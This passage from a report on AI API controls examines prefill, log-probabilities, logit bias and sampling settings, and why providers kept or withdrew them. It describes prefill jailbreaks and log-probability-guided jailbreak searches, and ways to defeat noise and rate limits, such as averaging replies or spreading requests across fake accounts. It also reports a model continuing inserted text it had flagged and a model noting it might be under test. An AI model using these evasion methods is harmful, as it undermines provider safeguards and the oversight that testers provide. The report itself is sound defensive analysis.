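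The last column comes closest to a test against an adaptive attacker. The researchers gave the model that wrote the inserted text five examples of the target's normal answers to imitate, and detection fell almost to zero. An attacker could collect such examples by asking a few harmless questions.

Even the higher rates are partly due to clumsy insertions. The researchers couldn't write into Opus 4.5's hidden reasoning, so they put the fake reasoning in a visible block, which the model rarely produces for casual questions. When Opus correctly flagged inserted reasoning and gave a reason, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time.

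Detection also depends on what the model is asked, and an attacker won't ask whether the text is genuine. Opus did worse in every condition when the question didn't mention a prefill attack, and better when it could reason before answering. In a separate test of 14 models on ordinary conversations, the researchers replaced an assistant turn and asked the model to continue. The models almost never objected that the turn wasn't theirs, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

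Models may also detect an insertion and still continue it. When the inserted text opened the answer, Opus flagged it but went along with it in 28% of cases, and in another 12% it returned to its own preference without flagging anything. When the insertion was an invented earlier turn, those figures were 4% and 28%. Across all models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.08$).

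Detection and resistance depend on different features of the inserted text. When another model reworded the insertion, the odds that Opus would detect it rose 4.7-fold, but resistance barely changed. When the insertion argued against Opus's usual preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose 32-fold and the odds of detection only 1.7-fold. The researchers asked about tampering only after the model had answered, so a model could recognise an insertion in hindsight without having used that knowledge while writing.

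The difference is even clearer on ethical questions and statements about seeking power. With inserted reasoning, Opus's resistance was 86.8% on these, up from 48.7% on everyday preferences, while its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. It mostly treated the bad reasoning as its own mistake or blamed the question. So a model can reject harmful text very reliably without knowing that someone else wrote it, and rejecting the text is more useful for preventing jailbreaks than detecting its source.

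Warning the model that some of its text might be an insertion might help. When the system prompt gave Opus this warning, its resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. But Opus also became more suspicious of text it had written itself, abandoning its stated position after a genuine earlier turn 12% of the time, up from 1%. A provider could add such a warning, though it might make the model less willing to continue a developer's legitimate prefill. These figures are also for preferences such as tea or coffee, and the effect on harmful requests could be quite different.

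Wang and colleagues worry mainly about safety testing. Testers often insert text into a model's answers to see what it does next, and a model that recognises the insertion may behave better than it otherwise would. A company that trained its models to spot prefills would make its own tests of this kind less reliable.

### Filters that read the request and the answer

A filter runs separately from the model, so a prefill that weakens the model's refusals doesn't weaken the filter. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested jailbreaks against whole systems, with filters on both the request and the answer. Nearly every type of jailbreak could be detected by at least one filter, so studies that test only the model may overstate how often these attacks work in practice.

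One filter wouldn't necessarily give a company that level of protection. If the company ran several and blocked anything that any of them flagged, the false alarms would add up. Five filters that each wrongly flag a different 1% of harmless requests would together block 5%. The study also found that the filters could still improve the trade-off between catching harmful text and letting harmless text through.

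Kwon recommends placing a safety classifier on the request, where nothing the attacker writes in the answer can affect it. This works if the request itself looks harmful, but, like J-Anchor's first step, it is vulnerable to disguised requests. A caller could also ask an innocent question in the user's message and put the harmful details in the prefill, so if an API allows prefill, a filter on incoming text has to read both the user's message and the assistant's.

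Output filters, such as the one in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, suit the problem better because they can classify text regardless of who wrote its opening. But the filter must check the prefill and the continuation together. If a caller prefills "The shop's secret discount code is" and the model adds "blick", only the whole sentence shows that the model has given away a secret.

The best evidence on classifiers as a defence for closed models comes from Davies and colleagues' attack on those used with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Their search adapted to each classifier and eventually got past it, but it triggered so many flags that the provider would probably have closed an ordinary account. Someone who jailbreaks a model with a prefill would still have to get past a classifier like these.

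Those classifiers target biological misuse, so they wouldn't catch the fake grassroots posts that Anthropic's auditors occasionally got from Opus 4.5 by prefilling its responses. Blocking most of the less dangerous material would still depend on the model's own training.

### Limiting what log-probabilities reveal

A company can return fewer log-probabilities, make them less precise, or restrict how often a caller can request them. Returning fewer log-probabilities stopped most of Zhang and colleagues' attacks on Llama-2-70B, but it worked much less well when the attacker could also prefill the model's response.

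Listing only one token would make a search for jailbreaks much harder, especially with rounding. Suppose a model opens its answer with either a refusal token or a compliant one, and the attacker raises the chance of the compliant token from 0.010% to 0.030%. If the API lists the compliant token, the attacker sees its log-probability rise from −9.21 to −8.11. If it lists only the refusal token, that token's log-probability moves from −0.0001 to −0.0003, and both round to 0.00 at two decimal places. The attacker would see no change until the chance of the compliant token reached about 0.5%, when one reply in 200 would already start with it.

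This would also remove most of the value for honest users. A developer who wants to know how much more likely a model is to answer "yes" than "no" needs both tokens on the list.

Rounding log-probabilities does much less to stop the attacker's search if the compliant token stays on the list. In the invented search from the section on log-probabilities, the prompts the attacker kept scored −9.2, −8.1, −6.0, −3.2 and −0.9. Rounded to whole numbers, these become −9, −8, −6, −3 and −1, so every improvement still shows. But an honest user who saw −1 would know only that the probability was between 22% and 61%. Finer rounding should still be enough to hide a model's number format, because detecting the format depends on the exact values.

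Adding noise has a similar problem. OpenAI's API already had a little noise by accident, and attacks on its closed models still succeeded. In Hayase and colleagues' search, the scores of the best and worst prompts usually differed by at least 3. Even if OpenAI had raised the noise to a standard deviation of 1, measuring each score once would have ranked two prompts that far apart correctly about 98% of the time.

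For smaller differences, the attacker can repeat a request and average the results. If the noise is independent each time, averaging 100 replies reduces a standard deviation of 1 to 0.1. The search then needs up to 100 times as many queries, which could deter attacks that already need thousands. A provider could also return the same noise whenever a caller repeats a prompt, so that averaging doesn't reduce it. The attacker might get around this by averaging over prompts with trivial differences.

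Rate limits target the main weakness of these searches, the number of requests they need. With a limit of 1,000 log-probability requests per account per day, PAL without fine-tuning would take nearly four days per success against GPT-3.5 Turbo, based on its average of 3,700 queries. The limit wouldn't affect TAP, which reads only text and needed 29 queries per success. If the same limit applied to logit-bias requests, the slow recovery of one full output would take about a year, because it needs 370,000 requests.

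That assumes one account. With 1,000 accounts, the same recovery would take 370 requests from each and finish within a day. Anthropic has reported distillation operations that used thousands of fake accounts, so a rate limit works only if the company can tell which accounts belong to the same person. The limit would also slow down researchers and developers who use log-probabilities to score large collections of text.

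## Why companies kept, limited or withdrew these controls

The controls that help attackers are also useful to ordinary programmers and people who test models for safety, who lose a tool when a company withdraws one. OpenAI never offered prefill in its chat API, while Anthropic promoted it for two years and then removed it. Companies have sometimes explained such decisions, but in other cases outsiders can only infer the reason from the timing.

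### What honest users gain

Anthropic recommended prefill for role-play as well as JSON. Starting a reply with a character's name in square brackets helped Claude stay in character. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude has been playing Sherlock Holmes for 50 turns when the user asks about a photograph of a muddy shoe, and it answers as an AI assistant. When the developer adds role instructions and prefills Holmes's name, Claude makes deductions from the colour of the mud.

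Claude 2.1 could take in around 500 pages of text, but it often wouldn't answer a question that depended on one sentence in them. *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* (The Decoder) describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers put a sentence declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" in the middle of a legal text, and Claude refused to recognise the holiday when they asked about it. According to *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (Willison, December 2023), starting Claude's answer with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" raised its score on Anthropic's test from 27% to 98%.

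So Claude could usually find the sentence all along. Anthropic explained that it had trained the model to avoid answering when a document didn't properly support the answer, which made it less likely to rely on a single sentence that looked out of place. The prefill overrode that training, much as a prefill jailbreak overrides training meant to prevent harm.

Log-probabilities are most useful when a program has to choose between a few labels. Suppose the clothes shop uses a model to sort emails, and the model gives one email a 55% probability of "return" and 43% of "exchange". If the API returns only text, the program gets "return", just as it would for a perfectly clear email. The probabilities would let the program pass the doubtful email to a person. Without them, the shop could estimate the probabilities by sending the same email 100 times and counting the answers, but the estimate would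 have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Either way, the shop would have to check the probabilities against emails it has already sorted, because a model that gives a label 90% isn't necessarily right 90% of the time.

A developer in the forum thread *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* reports that OpenAI's API leaves out special tokens, such as the one that starts a function call, and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If a model had a 30% chance of calling a function, 42% of answering "yes" and 28% of answering "no", the API would report 60% for "yes" and 40% for "no". The ratio between the two answers would be right, which is enough for choosing a label, but each figure would overstate the model's confidence.

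*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* showed that customers can also use log-probabilities to detect when a provider has changed a model without telling them. Detecting the same change from the text alone would take many more requests.

### What auditors gain

Anthropic blocked prefill for customers of Claude Opus 4.6 but left it available to the auditor model that tests Claude before release. Anthropic says prefill has modest extra value for getting a model to describe itself. A model that deflects a direct question may reveal more when the auditor has written the start of its answer.

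The block changed the audit. Anthropic told the auditor to rely more on complete invented turns for every model it tested. It also told the model that scores the transcripts to ignore Opus 4.6's behaviour after a partial prefill when judging many of the criteria, because customers could no longer exploit it. That makes sense if the aim is to measure what customers can do, but readers could learn little from the published scores about how Opus 4.6 would behave if a bug or a reseller's software let prefills through.

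Anthropic's researchers also have access that resembles a raw completion endpoint. They can have Claude write the user's next message, to see what it expects a user to say, or sample text in the style of its pretraining data. Most of Claude's training in how to behave applies to the assistant role, and these methods produce text outside that role. Manual investigations of this kind found no evidence of hidden goals in Opus 4.6. Customers can't repeat them because the public API always has Claude write as the assistant.

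Outside researchers have used prefill in similar ways. Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, used it to get models to list subjects they refuse to discuss. Their method found 31 of 36 such subjects within 1,000 prompts on a small open-weight model whose safety training data was public. They then ran it on a Claude Haiku model, which they could do only because Anthropic's API accepted prefills. Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it, and prefilling was among the most effective ways to extract it.

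The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) points towards special access for evaluators instead of open settings. It calls for developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions, to the models' reasoning where it is available, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators who had a version without refusal training wouldn't need prefill for many tests of what a model knows, but they would still need it to test how the released model behaves when someone prefills its answer.

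### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

In 2024, Anthropic's documentation described prefill as a "unique ability" of people using Claude, and Anthropic told developers there that a few prefilled sentences could vastly improve Claude's performance. The first restriction came with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before it answers. Anthropic warned on its prefill page that the two didn't work together. The page doesn't explain why, but a plausible technical reason is that extended thinking has to come before the answer, and a prefill already starts the answer.

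By early 2025, Anthropic was under some public pressure to drop prefill altogether. In *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*, Sanders wrote that OpenAI had disabled prefill for safety, although it knew customers loved the extra control, and he asked Anthropic to do the same. He argued that if all the major providers blocked prefill, none would lose customers over it. The longer some kept offering it, the more likely the others were to give up and serve their models in less safe configurations too.

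Someone evidently from Anthropic replied that one reason for keeping prefill was that the company thought its Constitutional Classifiers were robust to it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, but an updated version had similar results on synthetic tests and raised refusals by only 0.38%. The company's reason is a good one for the kinds of harm the classifiers screen for, but not for others.

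Anthropic removed prefill a year later. The February 5, 2026 entry in its *Claude Platform* (2026) announces Claude Opus 4.6 and mentions that the model doesn't support prefilled assistant messages. Neither the entry nor the notes on the change in the model's system card give a reason.

The circumstances don't establish why Anthropic removed prefill from Opus 4.6. Blocking prefill closed a route to misuse, and the system card treats it as closed, but Anthropic's tests of the previous models had already rated that route as minor. The change also suited a model built around reasoning, since Anthropic was now recommending that Opus 4.6 decide for itself how much to think. But the API rejected prefills even when callers turned thinking off. Developers who had used prefill to get JSON also had an alternative, because Anthropic had made structured outputs generally available for the Claude 4.5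 models on January 29, a week earlier. This helps explain why Anthropic could remove prefill at that point, but it is a weaker explanation of why Anthropic wanted to.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now lists prefill as unsupported from the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview onwards. Haiku, Anthropic's line of small, fast models, was the last to drop it. When Claude Haiku 5.5 launched on October 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warned that code written for Haiku 4.5 could fail if it used prefills. Sonnet 4.5, which also accepted them, was due to retire on November 30. Haiku 4.5 and probably Opus 4.5 still accept prefills.

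### What the removal cost developers

In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complains that Anthropic removed prefilling without a deprecation period. Existing programs that were switched to the new model got errors wherever they used a prefill. ProAndMax's workaround converts each prefill into an instruction to begin the reply with those words. This keeps the program running, but it makes the opening likely rather than guaranteed.

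Some people ran into the block without having written a prefill. In June 2026, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, started the forum thread *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* because so many requests were failing with a message that the model doesn't support prefill. Antigravity itself had apparently ended those requests with an assistant message, and the user couldn't tell whether Anthropic or Google had changed something.

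Structured outputs weren't equally available to everyone either. When Opus 4.6 came out, they were still in beta for customers using Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry. Organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use them on the Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. Fable 5.1 also rejects prefills and forced tool calls, so these customers can only ask for the format they want in the prompt.

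Anthropic has limited other settings since then. Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, the API returns an error if a caller changes the temperature or either of two settings that restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. This stops attackers from raising the temperature to get past a refusal, which worked on Llama 2. Anthropic doesn't say in its release notes whether it intended this. In a later entry about Sonnet 4.6, it says that text generated with non-default sampling settings might not carry its watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies AI-written text. Fixed settings would make watermarking more reliable, which may be part of the reason for the change.

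### OpenAI's refusal to offer prefill

In the developer forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a member of staff, whom Do identifies as an OpenAI engineer, wrote that the company had no plans to allow prefill. The reason was that prefill is so effective that "it gets around some of our policy/safety training". The staff member wished OpenAI could allow it, because it is very useful for writing prompts, and added that the company wasn't withholding it to keep things simple for developers. The thread is about GPT-4o, so the post dates from May 2024 or later, but the staff member described the refusal as a general philosophy and not a new policy.

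Sanders separately gave the same account as the forum post, which isn't a formal policy. The refusal applied only to OpenAI's chat API, not its completion endpoint, and OpenAI still lets callers invent complete assistant messages.

Developers have looked for substitutes. In the thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, one developer wanted the model to continue from an assistant message with a small piece of added text. The developer tried sending the message back followed by a user message containing only the word "Continue", but the model sometimes started its answer again from the beginning. Another user replied that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, won't allow developers to continue an assistant message.

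### Log-probabilities and logit bias at OpenAI

OpenAI's chat API launched without log-probabilities and gained them in December 2023. Since March 2024, the reported values have not reflected logit bias. According to a developer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, the original GPT-5 models reject requests for log-probabilities with a message that reasoning models don't support them. GPT-5.1 and several later models return them if the caller sets reasoning effort to none.

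Even then, callers get unpredictable results. In one developer's tests, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all returned the log-probability of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also listed up to five alternatives, the most the developer tried. The other three failed with a server error when asked for two or more. Another developer later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for the full 20, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed. OpenAI normally tells callers when it has blocked a setting, so these vague server errors look more like a fault than a policy. The alternatives matter to an attacker running a random search, who needs to see the compliant token even when it isn't the most likely one.

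These tests stop at GPT-5.4, and support varies too much between models for the results to be a good guide to the GPT-6 ones.

Logit bias has also become unreliable. A developer in the thread about specific tokens gave the label "blog" a bias of −100, which should have banned it, but the model still output "blog" when asked to. The developer found that the bias worked only if the request didn't also set the temperature or a related sampling option, and accused OpenAI of ignoring several reports of the problem. For a business using logit bias to stop a classifier from overusing a label, a setting that silently does nothing may be worse than one that returns an error.

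Developers in that thread assume that OpenAI limits these controls to stop people from stealing its models. That is a reasonable guess about the 2024 change, given what prompted it. Distillation could be a reason to limit log-probabilities more generally. In the toy model from the first section, a copier who sees one sampled answer learns only that the model chose "blick". With the log-probabilities, the copier also learns that "dorv" had a chance of 11.66% and "zan" 0.58%, and can train a new model to match the whole distribution. But concern about copying doesn't explain why log-probabilities become available again when reasoning is turned off, since the final answers are worth copying in both cases. OpenAI may not have built the feature for answers that follow hidden reasoning, or it may worry about what people could learn about the reasoning from those numbers.

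### Google, the cloud resellers and open-weight developers

Google has been more permissive than OpenAI, at least on its cloud service, which accepted a final assistant message for Gemini 2.5 Flash and returned log-probabilities for Gemini 2.0. But Google changed its API after Carlini and colleagues' disclosure, which suggests it was willing to limit access to protect its models' internals.

Cloud companies that resell other developers' models add their own restrictions. Amazon Bedrock blocked Do's prefills for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama. It accepted prefills for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but returned errors when developers ran the same code with Sonnet 4.6. So Bedrock's rule depends on the model, as Vertex AI's does, and perhaps on which Bedrock interface the caller uses.

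Removing a control from a model is more reliable than removing it from one company's API. Anthropic's block on prefill for Claude Opus 4.6 has worked on both its own service and Google's. OpenAI's refusal to offer prefill was less effective if Do really was able to prefill GPT-4o through Azure, which is uncertain.

A reseller can create a gap in a control. Anthropic checks whether anything before Claude's preserved reasoning has been edited, but OpenRouter tells its customers that their requests to Fable 5.1 aren't subject to this check. The gap may be temporary, because Fable 5.2 has no exception for older accounts.

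DeepSeek and Mistral, which publish the weights of many of their models, have both offered prefill. DeepSeek introduced it as a beta feature called chat prefix completion, and Mistral's API has a setting that marks the last assistant message as the start of the answer. Blocking prefill would protect their open-weight models much less than it protects Claude, because an attacker could download the weights and prefill whatever they liked. An attacker couldn't do this with any model whose weights Mistral keeps private. Blocking prefill would still give the largest open-weight models some protection, because they need expensive hardware and a hosted API with prefill saves the attacker that expense.

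Anyone hosting an open-weight model also has to decide whether to allow prefill. According to Do, three popular programs for running models, Ollama, vLLM and TGI, accept a final assistant message by default. A business that builds a public chatbot on one of them could therefore offer prefill without knowing it, if its software passes on visitors' messages without checking each message's role.

### The case for keeping controls open

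Do recommends that every provider reject requests ending with an assistant message, and argues that this has no effect on normal use, although such a restriction broke some developers' programs in February 2026. People who favour open controls point out that restrictions burden all users, while the gain in safety depends on what other attacks are available. Best-of-N jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on most requests without using either control, and prefill achieved little against the Claude 4.5 models in Anthropic's tests.

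That argument is weaker for less resistant models. When a single prefill usually works, as it did on some open-weight models, forcing an attacker to send thousands of altered prompts instead is a real improvement, because the company has many more chances to notice the attack.

The stronger argument for openness is that it lets outsiders check a company's claims without its approval. Andriushchenko and colleagues could test prefills on Claude because anyone with an account could send one, which is no longer true of the newer models. A company that chooses its own testers can turn away critics or attach conditions to what they publish. It can also give known testers a different version of the model from the one it serves to customers, so testers can check for unannounced changes only from accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts.

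Open access also lets more people find faults. Developers trying to classify text noticed the faults in OpenAI's log-probabilities, and a formal access programme would probably have accepted few of those developers.

### The case for vetted access

Developers can prefill a response with a brace to get JSON, and attackers can use the same setting to make a response begin by agreeing to a harmful request. A provider can filter obviously harmful prefills, but attackers can disguise others. It may be easier to judge the customer than the text. Banning a verified customer is also more effective, because that person can't simply open another account, as the operators of large distillation schemes do.

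Anthropic already has much of what this would need. It offers its Mythos models only to organisations it has approved or verified. Since October 2026, businesses that resell access to Claude can tell Anthropic which customer sent each request, so that Anthropic can restrict that customer instead of the whole business. Its External Researcher Access Program lets researchers apply to keep using retired models, including Claude 3 Opus, which Andriushchenko and colleagues jailbroke with prefill in 2024.

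Vetting would also let companies give much deeper access than any public API offers. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs weights, activations and gradients, which no company would give to every paying customer. An auditor limited to public settings can learn only what the company considers safe to show everyone.

Sanders's point about competition is also a reason for vetting. If customers prefer APIs that give them more control, a company that is the only one to block prefill loses business to the others. If companies acted together, attackers would also find it harder to use one company's log-probabilities against another company's models.

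In practice, vetted access has so far fallen short of this. Anthropic's approved customers get an error when they try to prefill Mythos 5.1, just as the public does on Fable 5.1. Outside testers also often have very little time. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar risks, received its first version of the model on January 24, 2026, twelve days before the release. Apollo gave no formal assessment, because the model's output often included remarks that it might be in a test, and designing better experiments would have taken too long. Prefill wouldn't have solved that problem, but the case shows that testers who have access to a model also need enough time to use it.

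Checking whether a company has changed a model without announcing it takes ordinary accounts and only a few log-probabilities, so limiting log-probabilities to vetted users would defeat the purpose. Prefill on the most capable models is a better candidate for vetting, as long as the company gives outside testers access and lets them publish what they find.

### The main decisions, by date

Reasons marked "stated" come from the company or its staff. Those marked "inferred" are the likeliest explanations given the timing or the technology.

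| Date | Company | Control | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Raw completion | Planned no new public models for it | Better results from chat, computing capacity, prompt injection (stated) |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Log-probabilities | Added them to the chat API | Developers' needs (stated) |
| December 2023 | Anthropic | Prefill | Recommended it for questions about long documents | Better answers (stated) |
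| Early 2024 | Google | Log-probabilities with logit bias | Changed its API after researchers' warning | Trade secrets (inferred) |
| March 2024 | OpenAI | Log-probabilities with logit bias | Stopped biases from changing the reported numbers | Trade secrets (inferred) |
| May 2024 or later | OpenAI | Prefill | Confirmed that it wouldn't offer it | Safety (stated) |
| Early 2025 | Anthropic | Prefill | Kept it | Classifiers thought robust to it (stated) |
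| 2025 | Anthropic | Prefill | Didn't support it with extended thinking | Fit with reasoning models (inferred) |
| 2025–2026 | OpenAI | Log-probabilities | Returned them on some GPT-5 models, only with reasoning off | Fit with reasoning models, or distillation (inferred) |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Prefill | Removed it from Opus 4.6 and later models | None stated |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Prefill | Kept it for internal audits | Getting models to describe themselves (stated) |
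| April 2026 | Anthropic | Temperature and related settings | Blocked changes to them from Opus 4.7 | Possibly watermarking (inferred) |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Edits before preserved reasoning | Began blocking them for new accounts | Distillation (stated) |
| By September 2026 | Anthropic | Forced tool calls | Removed them from Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Fit with reasoning models (inferred) |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Raw completion | Shut down its remaining models | Declining use and reliability (stated) |
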